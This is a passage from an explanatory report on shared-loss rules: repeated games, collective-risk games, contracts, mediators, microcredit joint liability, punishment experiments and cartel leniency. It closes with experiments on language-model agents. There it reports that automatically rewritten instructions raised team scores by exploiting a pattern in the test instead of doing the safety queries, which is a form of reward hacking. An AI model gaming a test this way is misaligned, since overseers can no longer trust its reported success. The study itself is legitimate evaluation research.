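| Water-filling | 0.735 | 0.54% | 0 |
| θ = −1 | 0.386 | 0.56% | $159,700 |
| θ = −0.5 | 0.217 | 0.97% | $417,300 |
| Proportional | 0 | 1.40% | $1,324,800 |

Water-filling and the two intermediate rules improve on the actual cuts in every column. With θ = −1, the exchange would have gained most of the safety of water-filling while spreading the cuts much more evenly. The replay covers only one crisis and assumes that traders did nothing afterwards. It also cannot show how much leverage they would have chosen if they had known a different rule applied.

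## When can agents sustain cooperation by repetition or agreement?

In a single round under an equal split, the three agents in the building are careless because a lapse saves each of them 1. If they share losses every month, a lapse this month can also change what the others do next month, which may keep everyone careful without changing the rule.

### What a lapse costs in later rounds

Suppose each agent takes care until someone is careless, and is then careless in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The first agent to be careless loses 3 instead of 4 in that round, so it is better off by 1. In every later round it loses 9 instead of 4, so it is worse off by 5.

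Let the discount factor δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. The later losses are worth 5(δ + δ² + …) = 5δ/(1 − δ). The agent has no reason to lapse if this sum is at least 1, which means δ ≥ 1/6. The weight can reflect impatience or doubt about whether there will be another round. A perfectly patient agent just meets the condition if it thinks each round has a one-in-six chance of being followed by another.

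With *n* agents, a care cost of *c* and a loss of *D* per lapse, an agent gains *c* − *D*/*n* once and then loses *D* − *c* in every round. Mutual care is therefore an equilibrium if

δ ≥ (*c* − *D*/*n*) / (*D* − *D*/*n*).

With the building's numbers, the minimum is 0.38 for ten agents and 0.43 for thirty, and it rises towards *c*/*D* = 4/9 as the group grows. It stays below 4/9 because when everyone is careless, each agent is worse off by 5 per round, whatever the size of the group.

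The agents need to see only the total loss. This does not contradict Holmstrom's theorem about balanced rules, because ending cooperation adds a penalty to the shared loss. At δ = 1/6, each agent loses 1 from this penalty, or 3 in total, which is exactly the group fine needed for the building in a single round. Because nobody collects the penalty, nobody profits from a failure.

No single agent gains by abandoning the punishment, because carelessness is its best choice in any one round. But as a group, the agents would rather forgive the lapse, and if they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters lapses. A shorter punishment may be more believable. If the agents respond to a lapse with just one careless round, the lapsing agent loses 5δ, which is enough to deter it if δ is at least 0.20. With thirty agents, δ must be at least 0.74.

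The agents must also be unsure when their relationship will end. If they know which round is the last, they will be careless in it, because a lapse there has no later consequences. A lapse in the second-to-last round then has no consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Good and bad equilibria

The folk theorem extends these results to repeated games in general. Roughly, if agents value the future enough, any feasible average outcome can be sustained in equilibrium as long as each agent does better than the worst the others can force on it. In the building, the others can force an agent to pay 9, so mutual care qualifies because each agent then pays only 4.

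Repetition can also sustain unfair and wasteful outcomes. Agents 1 and 2 could take care in every round while agent 3 never does, so that they pay 7, 7 and 3. If either careful agent stops, everyone is careless from then on. The agent who stops would save 1 in that round but pay 2 more in every later round, so this arrangement is stable if δ is at least 1/3. It also remains an equilibrium for everyone to be careless in every round, however patient the agents are.

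The theorem does not predict which equilibrium agents will reach. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies this problem for households that schedule their appliances. In one example, two households prefer the same half of the day and pay $500 each if both use it. If one moves to the other half, it pays $550, counting the inconvenience, and the household that stays pays $250. Neither would move in a single round, but if they took turns, each would pay $400 on average. The household that moves first gives up $50 now to save $250 next time, so turn-taking is an equilibrium if δ is above 0.20.

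Perera and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. They used a higher inconvenience, which raised the threshold for δ to 0.50. At δ = 0.51, most populations still ended up with everyone using the preferred time. More populations learned to take turns at δ = 0.95. Agents may therefore need much more patience to find a cooperative equilibrium than to maintain it.

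### When bad luck looks like a lapse

So far, losses have occurred only after a lapse. Suppose instead that a fire costs 90 and breaks out in 10 per cent of rounds even if all three agents take care. Each careless agent makes it 10 percentage points more likely. A lapse still saves an agent 1 on average, and if all three are careless, each still bears an average cost 5 higher per round than if all take care. But the agents see only whether there was a fire, and a fire may be due to bad luck rather than a lapse.

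If the agents punish any fire by being careless forever, mutual care is an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.71, because a lapse merely raises the probability of punishment from 10 to 20 per cent. Cooperation then lasts ten rounds on average, because fires happen even when nobody lapses. A temporary punishment is less wasteful, and at δ = 0.95 the shortest one that deters lapses is three careless rounds after a fire. The agents are then careless in 3 rounds out of 13, which costs each of them an average of 1.15 per round.

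Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyse cartels that face this problem. Member firms restrict their output to keep the price high, but a low price can result either from weak demand or from a rival that secretly produces more. The firms cooperate while the price stays above a threshold and compete for several periods after it falls below. Price wars therefore follow slumps in demand even when no firm has cheated. The firms may realise that the slump was bad luck, but if they never reacted to low prices, cheating would pay. (The cartel also shows that cooperation among agents can harm outsiders, in this case the customers.)

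### Losses that depend on a joint target

Some losses threaten everyone unless the group does enough to prevent them. Milinski and co-authors introduced the collective-risk game in 2008 to study this, with climate change in mind. Six players start with 40 each, and in each of ten rounds a player can give 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have not given. If it falls short, they all lose their remaining money with probability *p*.

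Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, who use the game to test language models, derive its equilibria for any risk below certainty:

- If the pool falls short, anyone who gave money would have done better to give nothing. The only equilibrium of this kind is therefore that nobody gives. It is always an equilibrium, because one player can give at most 40 and cannot reach the target alone.
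- If the pool exceeds 120, someone could have given 2 less without missing the target, so this is never an equilibrium.
- If the pool is exactly 120, a player that gave *x* keeps 40 − *x*. Its best alternative is to give nothing and keep 40 with probability 1 − *p*. It therefore has no reason to change if *x* ≤ 40*p*.

On these terms, six players can give at most 240*p* in total, so they can reach 120 only if *p* is at least one half.

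| Risk if the target is missed | Each player's average if nobody gives | Each player's money if all give 20 | Can an equilibrium reach the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 20 | No |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | Only if all give 20 |
| 90% | 4 | 20 | Yes, if nobody gives more than 36 |

When the risk is high, a player prefers to do its part if the others do theirs, so giving nothing is not a dominant action. The target works like the flat penalty on a team, except that no outsider has to impose the penalty. If contributions would total exactly 120, any player who gives less exposes all six to the loss.

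In the original experiment, each player started with €40, and the pool paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, only about half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90 per cent, and most groups failed overall, so the success rate at 50 and 10 per cent was lower. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that players gave more when the risk was high, but most groups narrowly missed the target.

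Failure at 10 per cent is what the theory predicts for players who care only about money, since the group would have to spend 120 to avoid an average loss of 24. At 90 per cent, failure means that the players did not coordinate, and a near miss is especially costly. If a group gives 118, its members keep about 2 each on average, compared with 4 if they had given nothing and 20 if they had given another 2 in total.

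The study of resource heterogeneity repeated the 90 per cent version and also gave the members of some groups unequal holdings, from €20 to €60. Each group's holdings still add up to €240, so in theory it can reach the target. But equal contributions of €20 are no longer an equilibrium. A player with only €20 would give at most €18, because if it had to give more, it would do better on average to keep everything and take its one-in-ten chance of losing nothing. The group therefore has to agree on unequal contributions.

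Communication can help agents coordinate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better outcomes when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. These messages did not sway committed free riders, but they helped the other players keep contributing after their group fell behind.

*Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) shows that the way risk falls as contributions rise also matters. Suppose the risk fell steadily, from 90 per cent for an empty pool to zero at 120. If all six players gave 20, one that gave 18 instead would add only 1.5 percentage points to the risk, and its average holding would rise from 20 to 21.67. Giving 4 each is an equilibrium here. The risk is then 72 per cent, and players keep about 10 each on average, half of what they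 would have at the target. A sharp threshold can make cooperation easier because each player's full contribution is needed to avoid the risk.

### Binding payments and forfeits

If a court or a computer program can enforce promises, agents may not need repetition. In the building, each agent could promise to pay the other two 0.60 each if it is careless. A lapse would then cost it 3 + 1.20 = 4.20, more than the 4 it saves, whatever the others do. These payments stay within the group, so the rule remains balanced. Unlike the grim trigger, this agreement requires proof of who lapsed.

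Agents who can design such payments freely do not always reach an efficient outcome, even when they have complete information and contracts cost nothing. Jackson and Wilkie (2005) show this in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, where players make binding offers of payments that depend on how the game is played.

A two-agent example shows why. Being careful costs an agent 6, and the agents split any loss equally. The loss is 18 if both are careless, 8 if one is, and 0 if neither is. The table lists agent 1's total cost first, then agent 2's.

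| | Agent 2 takes care | Agent 2 is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes care | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Agent 1 is careless | 4, 10 | 9, 9 |

Agent 1 can stay careless and offer agent 2 slightly more than 1 to take care. Agent 2 then takes care, because the payment brings its cost just below the 9 it would otherwise bear. Agent 1's cost is about 5, made up of 4 plus the payment of about 1, which is less than the 6 it would bear if both took care. Agent 2 cannot prevent this with offers of its own, because agent 1 can promise to return whatever it receives. Agent 2 can do the same to agent 1, so each can keep its own cost to about 5. But mutual care costs 12 in total, so no way of dividing that cost keeps both agents to about 5.

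How agents make offers can change the result. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that, with two players, alternating offers lead to more of a certain type of efficiency than simultaneous offers do.

In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) proposes contracts whose terms follow from a formula, so agents only decide whether to sign. A signatory that defects forfeits a fixed amount, which no other player receives. In the two-agent example, an agent saves at most 2 by not taking care, so a forfeit of slightly more than 2 makes taking care the dominant strategy, and both agents lose 6 instead of 9. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is also dominant.

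Forfeits destroy value, but agents never pay them if the contract works. Fligler prefers them to payments between players because a player who receives part of a penalty can use it to pay the defector. In one of his examples, three players receive 7, 7 and 11 if all cooperate, and 16, 5 and 3 if only the first defects. A penalty of 10 would leave the first player with 6 after defecting. But if the other two split the penalty, they end up with 10 and 8. The second can then pay the first 2 to defect, which leaves each of them with 8 instead of 7. If the penalty is a forfeit that nobody receives, a defection leaves the first two players with 11 between them instead of 14.

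He proves that, with suitable forfeits, cooperation is the only equilibrium and no coalition can gain by deviating, provided that any two players face a prisoner's dilemma whatever the others do. The building meets this condition only with four or fewer agents, because in larger groups two agents bear too little of the loss they cause to benefit from taking care together. Forfeits still make care the dominant strategy in larger groups, but his proof about coalitions does not apply to those groups.

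His result is consistent with Jackson and Wilkie's because he limits what agents can do if they refuse to sign. In the two-agent example, an agent that could refuse and then pay the other to take care would again pay about 5 instead of 6. Forfeits also need an outsider to collect or destroy them, and an outsider that keeps the money would profit from failure. If the outsider penalises a careful agent by mistake, the group loses that money, whereas a mistaken payment between agents stays within the group.

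### Acting through a mediator

A mediator is a third party to which agents can hand over their decisions, and it acts for them according to a plan that everyone knows in advance. It can make cooperation conditional without payments. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares such mechanisms using language models, gives the example of drivers who let a navigation system choose their routes.

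In the building, the mediator could take care on everyone's behalf if all three agents delegate to it, and otherwise be careless on behalf of any who do. If the other two delegate, an agent loses 4 by joining them and 9 by staying out and being careless. It can't free-ride, because its refusal changes what the mediator does for the others in the same round. Delegating is also safe, because if either neighbour refuses, the mediator is careless on the agent's behalf, as the agent would have been anyway. The mediator only has to know who has delegated and doesn't have to trace any loss.

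The drawback is that one refusal ends cooperation for everybody. If the mediator took care whenever at least two agents delegated, two could cooperate without the third and lose 7 each instead of 9. But the third would lose only 3, so each agent would want to be the one that stays out.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators and contracts can each support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. For repetition, another round must be likely enough. In the dilemmas they study, universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all three mechanisms. With the building's mediator, for example, an agent gains nothing by delegating if the other two refuse.

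### Contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) avoids the inefficiency of freely chosen payments by letting one agent propose a contract that every other agent can veto. The contract's payments sum to zero and can include a fee for signing. The paper proves that every equilibrium without empty threats is efficient if the proposer can choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts and everyone observes the state of the game.

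The proposer must leave the others no worse off than they would be without a contract and keeps the rest of the gain, so it wants the total gain to be as large as possible. In the two-agent example, agent 1 can propose that both take care and charge agent 2 a fee of just under 3. Agent 2 accepts because it pays slightly less in total, including the fee, than the 9 it would pay otherwise. Agent 1 pays about 3, so it no longer prefers to pay agent 2 to be the only one taking care.

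The result is efficient but can be very unequal. In the building, the proposer could charge the other two almost 5 each for signing, which more than covers its own cost of 4. A limit on payments would make the outcome fairer but might prevent some efficient contracts. Letting several agents propose contracts does not solve the problem. An agent may then choose a contract that strengthens its position when another agent proposes, and the equilibrium can be inefficient.

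Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games, with groups of two, four and eight agents that learned by reinforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups with contracts reached the best joint outcome at every size. Agents that learned separately did not, and neither did agents that could give rewards to others but could not commit to doing so in advance.

A more complex game, Cleanup, rewards agents for eating apples, which grow only if the agents keep a nearby river clean. Cleaning brings no reward by itself, so the contract transfers up to 0.2 in reward from the other agents to an agent for each piece of waste it removes. Standard training with contracts worked less well with four or eight agents, probably because the proposer had to choose between contracts before the agents had learned how to respond to them.

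The researchers therefore first trained the agents under randomly drawn contracts, and only then let them propose and accept contracts. In Cleanup and the two other complex games, this two-stage method did at least as well as a single controller trained to direct all the agents, except in a harvesting game with two agents, which had enough apples that there was hardly any dilemma. In a simple public goods game, the controller did better than the two-stage method but not better than standard training with contracts.

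Contracts sometimes outperformed the controller, possibly because the number of joint actions it has to consider grows exponentially with the number of agents, so matching it does not prove that the agents reached the optimum. The researchers designed each type of contract by hand, and the agents had to settle only one number, such as the payment for a piece of waste. The program applied the payments automatically, and no agent could break a contract after signing it.

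## Does a shared penalty make agents watch one another?

Agents can often tell which of them was careless, even when an outsider sees only the joint loss. Neighbours, for example, know who leaves candles burning. If all the agents pay for one agent's lapse, each has a reason to choose careful partners, watch them and object when they slip. A shared penalty could then prevent losses even if each agent's own share is too small to make that agent careful.

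Economists have tested this claim mainly in microcredit, which provides small loans to poor people without collateral. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh became known for lending to groups whose members are responsible for one another's debts.

### Why a cosigner would watch a neighbour

*Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) models two neighbours who borrow from the same bank. Each chooses a safe or a risky project, and the neighbours can see each other's choice but the bank can't. A borrower whose project fails pays nothing.

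Suppose each loan costs the bank 90. The safe project returns 150 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The risky one returns 180 but succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If borrowers choose the safe project, the bank breaks even by asking for 100 back. But with that repayment, a borrower earns 0.6 × 80 = 48 on average from the risky project and 0.9 × 50 = 45 from the safe one. The borrower therefore chooses the risky project, and the bank can expect to lose money.

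Now suppose a borrower whose own project succeeds must also pay 20 if the neighbour's fails. The bank can then lower the repayment to 98 and still break even on safe projects. The neighbours earn 45 each if both choose the safe project and 44.40 each if both choose the risky one, so as a pair they prefer the safe project.

A borrower acting alone would still gain 3 by switching to the risky project. But the switch would now cost the neighbour 5.40, so the neighbour has a reason to stop it. The cosigner's payment therefore works only if the two borrowers can observe and influence each other. Stiglitz assumes that observing costs nothing and that the two borrowers choose their projects jointly.

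Cosigning also makes borrowers take on risks that a bank could bear more easily. Stiglitz proves that the benefit outweighs this drawback when the cosigner's payment is small. He also expects careful borrowers to team up with one another, leaving the riskiest to group together.

Agents have less incentive to watch one another in large groups. In the building, when one agent lapses under an equal split, each of the other two loses 3, so either would spend 2 to prevent it. With nine agents, each of the others loses only 1, so none of them would spend 2, although together they lose 8. Each would also prefer that someone else do the watching and bear the ill will. Grameen's groups had about five members.

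Stiglitz reports a default rate of about 2 per cent for Grameen, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for some other lenders. That comparison can't isolate the effect of shared liability, because the lenders differed in many other ways.

### When one default leads to another

*Group lending, repayment incentives and social collateral* (Besley and Coate, 1995) finds that joint liability can reduce repayment as well as increase it. Suppose two borrowers owe 100 each, and the bank will lend to neither again unless it receives the full 200. A borrower repays only if future loans are worth more to them than the payment.

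| Value of future loans to the two borrowers | Bank receives under separate liability | Bank receives under joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 60 | 100 | 200 |
| 150 and 60 | 100 | 0 |

In the first pair, the second borrower would default on a separate loan, but under joint liability the first pays for both. In the second pair, the first borrower would pay 100 to keep its access to credit but not 200, so it defaults too.

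Social pressure can prevent this. If the second borrower in that pair would also lose goodwill it values at 50 by letting its neighbour down, it would pay its 100 to avoid a total loss of 110, and the bank would receive everything. Joint liability is therefore more promising where neighbours can make defaulting unpleasant.

*Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) describes a study of an episode in India in which a fatwa led Muslims to default on their microfinance loans. Borrowers with loans from several groups tended to default in the groups with more Muslims, where those willing to repay faced a heavier burden. About 80 per cent of groups repaid either everything or nothing, compared with 20 per cent of neighbourhoods. Joint liability would explain that difference, but peer pressure across a whole neighbourhood would not.

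A high repayment rate doesn't prove that borrowers are better off. Arnold, Reeder and Steger show in *On the Viability of Group Lending when Microfinance Meets the Market* that lenders in a competitive market may offer individual loans even when group loans have higher repayment and lower interest rates, because the penalties and sanctions in group lending can waste so much.

### What happened when lenders changed the rule

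Giné and Karlan worked with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines to test the effect of joint liability. In 2004 and 2005, the bank released the members of 80 randomly chosen lending centres from liability for one another's loans and kept the old rule in 89 others. Borrowers in both kinds of centre still met every week and repaid in front of the group. Because existing members had joined under joint liability, the trial separated the rule's effect on their behaviour from its effect on who joins.

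The change had no detectable effect on repayment over almost three years. At maturity, borrowers owed on average 0.2 per cent of their balance, and the estimated effect was a fall of 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.2. The evidence on defaults is less precise. A month after maturity, 3.1 per cent of loans were still overdue. The paper's table shows that the change increased this share by 1.1 points, but its text reports a decrease of 1.1, with a margin of error of about 2.2. If the table is right, the trial can't rule out that the change doubled the share of overdue loans.

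Members seemed to watch one another less, perhaps partly because they no longer had to cover one another's missed payments. They became worse at saying how many payments others had missed, and new members became worse at predicting who would miss one. Bank staff seem to have taken over some of the enforcement. Fewer of the members who left had been pushed out by their peers, and more by the bank's credit officers.

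The results on selection contradict the theory. Existing members knew newcomers better under individual liability, perhaps because they were happier to invite friends they would never have to punish. Centres also attracted more new clients and were less likely to dissolve. But borrowers with weaker social ties had more trouble repaying after the change to individual liability than those with stronger ties.

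In a second trial, the bank randomly assigned 124 new villages to group liability, individual liability, or group liability for the first loan only. Repayment again did not differ detectably. But the bank opened centres in only 68 of the villages and was more reluctant to open them without group liability, so borrowers may not have been comparable across arms.

Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*, found that group loans greatly reduced missed payments in India. From November 2007, Saath, a lender in Ahmedabad, offered only group loans, but borrowers kept their individual loans until they had repaid them. Carpena and colleagues followed 276 clients who switched at different times. They missed almost 20 per cent of monthly payments on individual loans and 0.1 per cent on group loans. After allowing for differences between borrowers and between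 months, group loans reduced missed payments by an estimated 11.2 percentage points.

Several things could explain why the two lenders' results differ. Philippine borrowers already had few overdue loans, and the weekly meetings kept their reputations at stake even without joint liability. At Saath, individual borrowers had repaid a visiting officer at home, whereas group members paid through a leader. Saath also changed its interest rate, loan sizes and instalments. Almost 80 per cent of eligible borrowers did not take a group loan, so the study covers only those who accepted the new terms. The Indian records show only whether a client's payment arrived, so a member whose partners paid for her might not appear to have missed a payment.

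Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues (2015), in *The Impacts of Microfinance*, compared group and individual loans in a randomised trial with over 1,000 women in 40 Mongolian villages. Repayment did not differ, but women with access to group loans were more likely to run a business, and their households ate more. Individual loans had no significant effect on poverty. The group rule may have discouraged members from spending loans on anything but investment. However, individual borrowers also had to provide collateral and repaid at the bank's branch instead of in meetings, so the trial did not isolate the effect of shared liability.

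### Paying to punish

Joint liability gives members a reason to correct one another, but some member still has to act on it. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) studied whether people would pay to do so. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or contribute them to a project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member, so it cost the contributor 0.6 and gave the others a total of 1.2. In some rounds, members could then see what each had contributed and pay to reduce one another's earnings.

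When groups stayed together, members contributed 7.5 tokens on average without punishment and 17 with it. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, the averages were 3.7 without punishment and 11.5 with it.

Self-interested people would not necessarily punish, even in a lasting group. Suppose a member spends 5 tokens on punishment that makes a free rider contribute 10 more. Each of the other three members, including the punisher, gains 4 from the extra contribution. Their total gain of 12 exceeds the 5 spent, but the punisher loses 1 and would rather let someone else punish. Punishing is therefore also a contribution to the group at one's own expense, and economists call leaving it to others second-order free-riding. Punishing those who fail to punish doesn't solve the problem, because someone must spend tokens on that punishment too.

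Many people punish others even when they gain nothing from it. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter made sure that no two participants met more than once, so punishers could not benefit if offenders later behaved better. Yet 84 per cent of participants punished at least once, spending 1 unit of money for every 3 they took away. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders. Shared penalties may therefore work better among people than self-interest alone would predict, but a designer who relies on anger needs to know whom people will be angry at.

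Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Participants punished contributors more often where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weaker. However, most participants were students, and 16 cities are too few to establish what causes the pattern.

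In these experiments, people could not retaliate directly because they did not know who had punished them. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let participants retaliate. They did so after about a quarter of punishments, cooperators became less willing to punish, and groups earned less than groups without any punishment.

### Talking before punishing

Members of a real group can usually talk to one another. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared communication with punishment in groups of eight who shared a resource that, like the aquifer, returned less the more they used it. In some versions, participants could pay a fee to fine another member. The table shows what share of the greatest possible gain the groups achieved.

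| What the group could do | Before the cost of fines | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 21% |
| Fine one another | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion improved the use of the resource but cost more than they saved. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose to adopt fines rarely needed them. These groups may have been more cooperative from the start, since others in the same version decided against fines and achieved only 56 per cent. The number of groups was also small. But talking also gives members a common standard, so they can tell a lapse from a disagreement about what each should do.

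### Why members may hide a failure

A shared penalty gives members a reason to prevent failures, but also to hide those that happen. Suppose one of two colleagues makes a mistake, both know about it, and each must pay 100 if their employer finds out. The employer has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it if neither reports it. Silence then costs each colleague 20 on average, while reporting costs each 100. If only the colleague who made the mistake were liable, the other could report it without losing anything.

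Doubling the penalty doubles the expected loss from both reporting and silence, so reporting still brings the larger loss. Better detection narrows the gap, but silence still brings the smaller expected loss as long as the fault might go undetected. Reporting can be the better choice if delay makes matters worse. If each colleague would lose 600 when the hidden fault was discovered, the expected loss from silence would be 120, and both would prefer to report it now.

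In Stiglitz's model, neighbouring borrowers who both choose the risky project agree not to tell the bank. He explains that neither gains by breaking the agreement if the other always has time to report the same thing. A lender could instead ask members whether a defaulter was unable to pay, and penalise only those who could have paid. Giné and Karlan cite a theoretical result by Rai and Sjöström that such a contract can do better than individual or group liability. It is unclear whether loan officers ask such questions in practice.

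Another remedy is to reduce the penalty for the first person to report. If the first colleague to report pays 10 instead of 100, reporting is better than staying silent, which costs 20. It is also safer, because anyone who waits may have to pay the full 100 if the other reports first. If both hurry to report and each is equally likely to be first, they pay 55 each on average, so the discount makes the failure more expensive for them than it was when they could hide it. If everyone who reported paid only 10, they would have less reason to avoid failures.

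Competition authorities offer cartel members such discounts, which they call leniency. A cartel is harder to break because secrecy also brings future profits. Suppose those profits are worth 30 to each member, the fine is 100, and the first to report pays no fine. With a 20 per cent risk of detection, silence is worth 30 − 20 = 10 and reporting is worth 0, so members who trust one another stay silent. At a risk of 40 per cent, silence is worth −10, and each prefers to report. Even at 20 per cent, a firm that expects a partner to confess does better to try to confess first. Leniency therefore works best when there is a real threat of investigation and the partners distrust one another.

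In 1993, the United States began to guarantee immunity to the first company to report a cartel before an investigation had started. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The increase alone doesn't show that fewer cartels formed, because nobody can count those that remain hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore used a model to infer their number from 20 years of American cases. Discoveries rose after the reform and then fell below their earlier level, as expected if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones. He estimates that the reform raised the detection rate by 62 per cent and reduced the formation rate by 59 per cent, though both figures depend on the model.

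Experiments let researchers observe cartels that authorities would miss. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) found that leniency deterred participants from forming cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Without leniency, some participants reported their cartel at their own expense to punish partners who had undercut the agreed price, so the shared fine helped enforce the agreement. Prices fell substantially only when the first participant to report received a reward as well as immunity.

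## Do AI agents respond to these rules as the theory predicts?

In the theory, agents choose the action that costs them the least. An agent built on a language model bears no costs itself. The person or firm it acts for pays for its lapses, so a sharing rule can influence the agent only through its instructions or training. Most experiments therefore describe a game and its payoffs in the prompt and record what the model chooses.

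### Paying to protect another agent

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turns Holmstrom's problem of hidden effort into a game for two agents. Each agent has to pick one of several options. One of them is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. The game has three stages:

1. Each agent either answers a question of its own, which earns it 0.35, or pays a query cost *k* to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe.
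2. An agent that has paid can post a warning.
3. Each agent picks an option. The team succeeds only if both pick the best safe one.

In the main test, a script plays the partner. The team succeeds if the tested agent queries and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 to the team, and the agent receives a share α of it. A query costs the agent *k* plus the 0.35 it could have earned, so it gains by querying only if

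α > 0.35 + *k*.

If *k* is 0.10, for example, an agent gives up 0.45 to make a query that brings the team 1. An agent with an equal share gets 0.50 of that and should query, but one with a share of 0.40 should not, although the team would be better off if it did.

Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of share and cost. Each model made 45 decisions per combination, or 3,015 in total. The last column shows the gap between the share at which a model started to query and the predicted share, averaged over nine query costs.

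| Model | Queries when it would lose by querying | Queries when it would break even | Queries when it would gain | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 79.3% | 99.5% | No threshold |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | No threshold |

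Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Their small errors mainly reflect what they did when they would break even, because Malenfant tested shares 0.05 apart around the threshold and interpolated between them. Opus's small error is misleading, because Opus queried in only 14.8 per cent of cases just below the threshold, where it would have lost little by querying, and more often further below, where it would have lost more.

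Fable paid for its partner's safety in almost every case where doing so lowered its own payoff. It understood the payoffs, since it answered all 1,005 questions about them correctly. In some of their explanations, Fable and Opus acknowledged the private loss and put the partner's safety first, but a model's explanation may not reveal what caused its choice.

This generosity did not carry over to the full game, in which another copy of the model plays the partner. Fable queried 55.6 per cent of the time when querying was free, 5.6 per cent at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Its teams never succeeded, whatever the cost of querying.

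Sol and Opus cooperated more in the full game than their private interests justified. Each agent earns 0.15 for picking the right option and 0.50 for team success. If both query at a cost of *k*, each gets 0.65 − *k*, compared with 0.35 if neither does, so querying benefits the pair up to a cost of 0.30. But an agent whose partner queries can get 0.50 without querying itself, so it gains by stopping once the cost exceeds 0.15. At a cost of 0.30, Sol still queried 70 per cent of the time and Opus 45.6 per cent. At 0.40, these rates fell to 4.4 and 13.3 per cent. The scripted test spelled out the agent's private share, which may have led Sol to treat its own payoff as the goal.

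The problem is harder in larger groups, because one agent's failure spoils the result for everyone. At a cost of 0.10, an agent gives up 0.45 for a chance at 0.50, so it has to be 90 per cent sure that all the others will do their part. In a group of ten, that means being 98.8 per cent sure of each of the other nine. Opus queried 90 per cent of the time in groups of two and 14.7 per cent in groups of ten. Sol still queried 96 per cent of the time in groups of ten, but only 68.9 per cent of its groups succeeded.

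Rewarding agents for the team's result can also teach them to avoid the effort. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions by trial and error to raise its score. The new instructions raised the success rate of Muse's teams from 22.2 to 100 per cent and cut their query rate from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the standard game, the option that looks most valuable is always unsafe, so the new instructions told the agents to take the next best. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

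His alternative, CREDIT, trains on versions of the same case that look identical but have different unsafe options. It rewards a query only for the improvement over what would have happened without it, much like the difference rewards used to train teams of agents. With CREDIT, Muse's agents queried every time and succeeded in all three settings. Smaller models also passed on more information, but often failed to use the warnings they received.

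### Sharing the risk of a catastrophe

The agent's choice alone determines the outcome in Malenfant's scripted test, but in the collective-risk game the outcome also depends on five other players. The six players must together put 120 into a pool or risk losing the rest of their money. When that risk is below 50 per cent, the group does best if nobody gives anything.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 of these games with five models. They first had six copies of the same model play together at 11 levels of risk, from zero to certainty.

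| Model | Average given at zero risk | Groups that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Best possible | 0.0 | | 25.5 |

Every model except Grok gave about the fair share of 20 at every positive risk. People respond to the risk much more. In the original experiment, about half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent. Someone who strongly dislikes risk might reasonably give 20 even when the risk is low, but four of the five models also gave at zero risk, when giving costs the giver money and helps nobody.

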